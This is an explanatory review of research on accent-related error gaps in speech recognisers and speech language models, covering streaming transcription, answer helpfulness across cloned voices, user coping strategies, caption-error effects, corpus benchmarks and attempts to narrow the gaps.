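To reply quickly, an assistant has to start transcribing before the speaker finishes, and this can create an accent gap. When the recogniser Qwen3-ASR-1.7B transcribed audio in one-second pieces, its WER averaged 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for each of the other groups. When it had the whole recording first, the Scottish figure was 11.4%, in line with the rest. A company that tests its recogniser only on complete recordings could therefore miss a gap that appears when its product transcribes live speech.

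### The same question in a different voice

Newer assistants that work without a transcript use a speech language model, which receives the speaker's accent and voice as well as the words. Its answers could therefore differ with accent or voice even when it recognises every word. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models: LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni.

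The researchers cloned the voices of one female and one male speaker for each of six English accents, then had every synthetic voice ask the same 40 questions, with and without hesitations. The three models gave 2,880 answers, and another language model rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 without being given the speaker's accent or gender. Answers to the Eastern European female voice had the lowest average score, 3.15, and answers to the southern British female voice had the highest, 3.62.

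These scores measure the quality of answers, not of transcription. When the researchers asked the models to transcribe the questions, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni each had a WER of 5.8% on the Eastern European voices, their lowest or joint-lowest for any accent. Misheard words are therefore unlikely to explain these two models' less helpful answers. LFM2-Audio sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it, so its WER is a poor measure of how well it recognized speech. Poorly rated answers were mostly polite but vague, and about half as long as well-rated ones. Nearly all came from OmniVinci and LFM2-Audio.

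Each score is for answers to one cloned voice, so the 0.47-point gap doesn't establish a general penalty for Eastern European women. Anything distinctive about that speaker or the cloning could be responsible, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. Across all the ratings, accent had no significant effect on helpfulness (p = 0.33).

A smaller test with 18 people did find differences. Participants read sets of four answers, again without knowing the accents, and picked the most and least helpful. They ranked answers to the Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly below those to the US voices. Answers to the Indian voices ranked highest, so native speakers didn't consistently get better help. The study is a good reason to test answers as well as transcripts, but it needs to be repeated with many real speakers per accent.

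### Repeating, adjusting and giving up

People who run into these errors often change how they speak. Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, interviewed someone whose voice assistant ran a web search when asked to set a timer, then set the timer once the speaker switched accents. Another participant, who had an African accent, gave up on a voice assistant after repeated failures.

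In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) asked about such experiences on a larger scale. Between 2023 and 2025, they collected questionnaires and interviews from 215 regular users of voice technology who described themselves as speakers of under-represented US dialects. Most of the Atlanta participants were Black. The Gulf Coast group included French Creole speakers, the Miami Beach group was largely Caribbean and Hispanic, and the Tucson group was mainly Native American.

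Asked what they did when speech recognition failed, 83% of participants said they repeated themselves and 50% said they stopped using the technology. In the three locations where the questionnaire offered these options, 73% said they spoke louder and 71% said they slowed down. A Gulf Coast participant described using a "white voice" for Siri. Some people blamed themselves even though they thought the technology was at fault, and one in Atlanta reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language". Three-quarters of participants were still willing to provide voice samples to improve the software.

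The survey is better evidence of what these experiences are like than of how common they are. Liang and Wassink recruited through flyers, adverts and community groups, which may have attracted people with complaints. They also had no comparison group of standard-dialect speakers, who repeat themselves too when a device fails. The 50% who stopped using the technology can't all have quit permanently, since participants had to be regular users. Many probably meant that they gave up that time. The 80% figure for Tucson represents 20 of 25 people.

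Errors in captions can also affect what an audience thinks of the speaker. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, tested this with 207 US participants and one-minute clips of four talks by South Asian men. They used AI to give each speaker either an American or an Indian accent, so that his face, gestures and words stayed the same. Each participant watched one clip with accurate subtitles and one with errors, both in the same accent. The faulty subtitles came from Google Meet, whose WER on these clips averaged 31%. Ratings ran from 1 to 5:

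| What viewers rated | Accent | Accurate subtitles | Faulty subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | American | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Speaker | Indian | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Content | American | 4.26 | 3.80 |
| Content | Indian | 4.21 | 3.87 |

Viewers thought less of both the speaker and the talk when the subtitles contained errors, and they rated the speaker as less knowledgeable. The effect was about the same for both accents. But both versions of a clip had identical errors, whereas real captions have more errors for some accents than others. Speakers whose accents cause more errors are therefore likely to make a worse impression, even if viewers have no prejudice against the accents themselves.

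Kadoma and colleagues note that a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues found no such effect of caption errors on how viewers judged a speaker. Kim's experiment compared different people, whose appearance and delivery could have hidden an effect, so the newer design is stronger on this point. The newer experiment is less convincing on accent, because its AI-generated American voices kept traces of the original Indian accent and a pre-test found only a small difference between the two. It also used unusually poor subtitles, so the penalty may be much smaller at an error rate of 5% or 10%.

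## Non-native and regional accents tested on recorded speech

Most of the smart-speaker tests had few people for each accent and are hard to repeat on a newer device. Speech corpora help with both problems. Researchers record many people once, noting details such as birthplace and first language, and can then run the same recordings through several recognisers, including ones released years later. Often everyone reads the same text, so that pronunciation varies but wording doesn't, although people speak more carefully when reading aloud than in conversation.

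The Speech Accent Archive is a well-known collection of recordings in which speakers from all over the world read a 69-word passage beginning "Please call Stella". Linguists wrote the passage to include most of the sounds of English. Four of the studies below use the archive, so their results aren't fully independent.

### Earlier results in English, Dutch and Mandarin

DiChristofano, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition*, ran the archive's recordings of 2,713 people, born in 171 countries, through services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They scored the transcripts by word information lost (WIL), a relative of word error rate (WER) that can't exceed 1:

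WIL = 1 − H² / ((H + S + D) × (H + S + I))

where H is the number of words the recogniser got right, and S, D and I are the same error counts as in WER. WIL was 0.14 higher on average for people whose first language wasn't English. The gap was 0.17 for Google, 0.14 for Amazon and 0.11 for Microsoft. All three services did better with people who had started English young or had lived in an English-speaking country.

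They also did better with people born in NATO countries, which DiChristofano and colleagues link to the geopolitical power of the United States. That explanation is doubtful because their regression groups first languages only as English, other Germanic or non-Germanic. The NATO difference may instead reflect other European first languages or more exposure to English at school.

*Language variation and algorithmic bias* (Markl, 2022) tested the British English settings of Google's and Amazon's services. On recordings from the archive, WER was higher for second-language speakers than for British native speakers, by about 5 points with Amazon and about 8 with Google. The test of regional accents used recordings of 102 teenagers from nine cities in Britain and Ireland reading a version of Cinderella. Amazon's WER was about 11% for Cambridge and 20% for Belfast and Bradford, while Dublin and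 Leeds were within 2 points of Cambridge. Google also did worst with Belfast, but it did best with London teenagers of Caribbean descent, so errors don't simply follow an accent's prestige. With about 11 speakers per city, the order of the cities in the middle is uncertain.

The gaps in Dutch are much wider. Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a recogniser on 483 hours of speech from the Netherlands. On text read aloud, its WER was 26.1% for native speakers and 55.9% for non-native speakers. When people talked to a machine instead of reading, the figures were 39.8% and 61.4%. The gap narrowed because errors rose more for native speakers. Nearly all the non-native adults were beginners or lower-intermediate learners, who may stumble over words as well as have an accent, so these figures can't be assumed to hold for fluent speakers.

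Feng, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition*, tried two other designs of recogniser on the same Dutch recordings and found a non-native gap of 23 to 25 points on read text. They also tested native speakers of Mandarin from seven regions of China. The character error rate for the worst-recognised region, Min, was only 2 to 3 points above that for the best. The Mandarin gaps may be so much smaller partly because the test recordings came from the same collection as the training data, while the Dutch ones did not.

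Both papers break words into phonemes, the individual speech sounds of a language, to see which ones the recogniser gets wrong. For non-native speakers, the sounds it got wrong most often included the vowels in Dutch *huis* ("house") and *nu* ("now"), which learners find difficult. In the later paper, most groups shared most of their five worst sounds, and Feng and colleagues concluded that pronunciation differences explain only a fraction of the gaps. Their method can't really support that conclusion, because two groups can have the same five worst sounds while one has twice as many errors on each.

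Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues (2023), in *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*, replaced reading with conversation. Their corpus contains almost 40 hours of video calls between people who knew each other, with more than 40 self-described accents. Whisper had a WER of 19.7% on these calls, compared with 2.7% on the "clean" audiobooks of LibriSpeech. (An unnamed company's system did slightly better on the calls, at 18.7%.)

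The 17-point difference reflects more than accent, since even phone calls between relatives typically have a WER of 11%. Comparing accents within the corpus is more informative. All the systems did worse with Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian English, but Whisper and the company's system were more consistent across accents than the older wav2vec 2.0.

### Have the gaps narrowed since 2021?

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether larger models and more training data fix these problems, as developers often expect. The study covered 16 recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech through several versions of Whisper to Google's Chirp 3 and Meta's Omnilingual. It used eight sets of recordings from four corpora, none of which the developers had used to evaluate these models. For each set, the researchers took the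 highest average WER for any accent and subtracted the WER for standard US English, or for standard southern British English in a corpus from Britain and Ireland.

Averaged over the 16 models, the gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish compared with southern British speakers, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented compared with US readers of *The Little Prince*. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. One was L2-ARCTIC, a corpus of non-native speakers at a US university, where the best model for Vietnamese-accented speech still had a gap of 10 points. The other was the British and Irish corpus, where the gap widened again with the latest releases. The newest model's gap there was 9.2 points, which matched the average for the whole period.

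Metzger and colleagues also measured setbacks, using what they call mean degradation. This is the average increase in WER across every pair of models in which the later one has a higher WER than the earlier one. If three successive models have WERs of 10%, 30% and 20%, the increases are 20 points (first to second) and 10 points (first to third), so the mean degradation is 15 points. On one list of short sentences, mean degradation was 14.1 points for people whose first language is Nkore, which is spoken in Uganda, and 2.7 points for US speakers.

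The study is good evidence that wide gaps still existed in 2025, but weaker evidence that progress has stalled for non-native speakers in general. Picking the worst accent in each set shows how badly recognisers can do, but not how they do for a typical non-native speaker. The corpus containing the Nkore speakers has 102 non-native speakers from 21 language backgrounds, about five per language, so one or two people who are unusually hard to recognise could put their whole group last.

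Mean degradation is also measured in absolute percentage points, which makes setbacks look larger for groups that already have high error rates. If a weaker model makes 50% more errors for everyone, a WER of 4% rises by 2 points and a WER of 20% rises by 10. A contrast like the one between Nkore-accented and US English could therefore appear even if every setback had raised both groups' error rates by the same proportion.

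The result also depends heavily on one model, Meta's MMS, which produced the largest jumps in WER. For Nkore-accented speakers, its WER on the short sentences was 65 points higher than that of the Whisper version before it. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages and reported that Whisper beat it on some standard tests. Few developers would have replaced Whisper with MMS for English, so this jump is weak evidence about the products people use. But MMS wasn't the only newer model to make errors that an older one had avoided. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, which has topped a public leaderboard with a WER of about 5%, transcribed a Nkore-accented speaker's "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say", which a 2022 version of Whisper had transcribed correctly.

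The test for trends could easily have missed a gradual improvement. With only 16 models, a correlation between release date and gap must be stronger than about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the six sets without a significant decline don't show that the gap stayed the same. In one of those six sets, the US comparison uses a single recording, which one of the researchers made.

The study includes no models from 2026, but newer tests suggest that the gaps persist. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) covers 14 English accents in long conversations. For several models, WERs for the best- and worst-recognised accents differed by more than 10 percentage points. Better average accuracy didn't guarantee more equal results. NVIDIA's Parakeet V3 had a lower average WER than its Canary-1B (9.2% against 11.2%) but a wider relative gap (48% against 26%). *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) used new recordings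 of six accents, including Scottish, Indian and Japanese, to reduce the chance that models had already been trained on them. It also found substantial gaps between standard and accented English.

### Training data, first languages and developers' tests

Scarce training data is the best-supported explanation, at least for regional accents. The 2021 Dutch recogniser, trained without Flemish speech, had a WER of 40.5% on text read by Flemish teenagers and 17% to 23% for teenagers from the four Dutch regions. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg later trained their own models on a mixture that included 266 hours of Flemish (*Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, 2026). When Flemish teenagers talked to a machine, one of those models recognised them better than any of nine systems from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. The newer model also had a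 different design, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

Markl gives an example of a transcription error caused by missing data. Many of the Belfast teenagers pronounced "hair" with the vowel that a speaker of the prestige British accent would use in "her", and the recognisers transcribed it as "her".

Recordings for testing are scarce too. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) presents new recordings of 57 speakers, made because existing collections of accented English had almost no suitable recordings. One collection had a category for Nepali-accented English, but the speakers in that category came from India.

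Some of the non-native gap in spontaneous speech may come from disfluency rather than accent. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites research in which learners used fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers, and a separate test in which Whisper correctly transcribed only 56% of disfluent words.

Another possible cause is how much a speaker's first language differs from English. In *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) scored languages from 0 (identical to English) to 100 (unrelated) and compared the scores with the error rates of four recognisers on six corpora. Errors generally increased with distance in five of the six corpora, but distance explained between 1% and 56% of the variation in error rates. The link was clearest in the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same passage,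 and weaker in the Edinburgh conversations and in a collection of African-accented English that includes medical speech.

When Cheng and colleagues pooled the corpora, the small version of Whisper made about 50% more errors at the far end of the distance scale than at the near end. Their analysis accounts for differences between corpora but not for repeated recordings of the same person, so its very small p-values overstate the certainty. Distance also doesn't predict some results. Among the ten largest language groups in DiChristofano and colleagues' test, Spanish speakers were in the bottom three with Mandarin and Russian speakers, although Spanish is much closer to English than Mandarin is.

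The sixth corpus, Fair-Speech, shows the opposite pattern, with fewer errors for speakers whose first languages are more distant from English. Meta recruited all the speakers in the United States, and many of the non-native speakers seem to have little foreign accent. Cheng and colleagues asked four people to tell native from non-native speakers in 100 clips, and they were right only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a first language has little effect on how someone speaks English, its distance from English can't matter much, and differences among the native speakers may matter more.

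Cheng and colleagues also compared each recogniser's internal description of a recording with its average description of native speech. The more distant a speaker's first language, the further the recording tended to be from that average, even in the deeper layers of the network. The networks evidently keep information about accent. One recogniser, Canary, separated the speakers just as clearly as the others, but its error rate was less closely linked to that separation, so keeping the information doesn't by itself cause errors.

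Metzger and colleagues put more weight on what developers choose to measure. Developers use standard tests partly to check that a new model isn't worse than the old one, but they may not notice if it gets worse on an accent those tests leave out. The developers of these models reported 61 evaluations, only 12 of which used a collection designed to cover different accents. Four of the ten model families, including MMS and Omnilingual, had no such evaluation.

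If developers report only one average, they can miss a rise in errors for some accents, even when the collection they test on has varied accents. VoxPopuli, the collection of European Parliament speeches, has 29 hours of non-native English in about 1,800 hours of transcribed speech. If the WER on those 29 hours rose from 20% to 40%, the average for the whole collection would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points.

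The benchmark explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. MMS and Omnilingual fit it, since their developers did not test them on accents and both had large setbacks. But both were also trained on more than 1,000 languages, which alone could explain their weak results in English. Testing on accented speech is also not enough to prevent setbacks, because developers still have to act on the results. Canary-Qwen's developers used accented speech in three of their nine evaluations, and the model still did worse than older versions of Whisper on some accents.

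### Attempts to narrow the gaps

The simplest remedy is to let people choose a setting for their own variety of English. DiChristofano and colleagues tried all 16 of Google's English settings, including those for Ghana and New Zealand, and kept each speaker's best transcript. This reduced the gap in WIL between native and non-native speakers from 0.17 to 0.14. When only the non-native speakers had the extra settings, the gap was still 0.10. Real users would gain less, because picking the best transcript requires knowing what the person said.

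Training on artificially altered recordings, known as data augmentation, doesn't necessarily help the worst-served group more than others. In the Dutch test described earlier, it didn't change the absolute gap between native adults and non-native teenagers.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of recordings, such as speech in one accent. *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper* (2025) applies this to speech by non-native speakers, children and older people from the corpus used in the other Dutch studies. The paper reports each group's WER before and after fine-tuning, but it doesn't specify whether any speakers appear in both the training and test recordings. If some do, the model could have learned their voices, and the results would be too optimistic for new speakers.

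Other attempts at fine-tuning have had mixed results. Feng and colleagues report that fine-tuning in their group's earlier work worsened recognition of non-native Dutch when people were talking to a machine. The group also tried domain-adversarial training, which pushes a network to discard information that identifies the speaker's accent, and saw little or no improvement. In *PAREDA* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models of four sizes on Indian, Australian or Chinese accents. The medium-sized model improved on all three accents, whichever one it was trained on. The largest model did worse on Australian speech after being trained on it.

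A more targeted method trains a small add-on, or adapter, for each accent and leaves the main network unchanged. *Beyond WER* describes an experiment by Bagat and colleagues on L2-ARCTIC in which these adapters worked better than fine-tuning the whole model. A product using this method would first have to identify the speaker's accent, and a speaker with an unusual or mixed accent might not fit any adapter.

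Most users can't retrain these systems and depend on company updates. Zhang and colleagues found that all nine company systems still did significantly worse with non-native speakers of Dutch in the Netherlands, with a gap of up to 41.4 points. After testing Microsoft's service in June 2024 and July 2025, they concluded that company updates don't always improve recognition for the groups they studied or narrow the gaps between them. Google's latest systems, however, were substantially more accurate on the Dutch recordings than the older version the researchers had tried in 2024.
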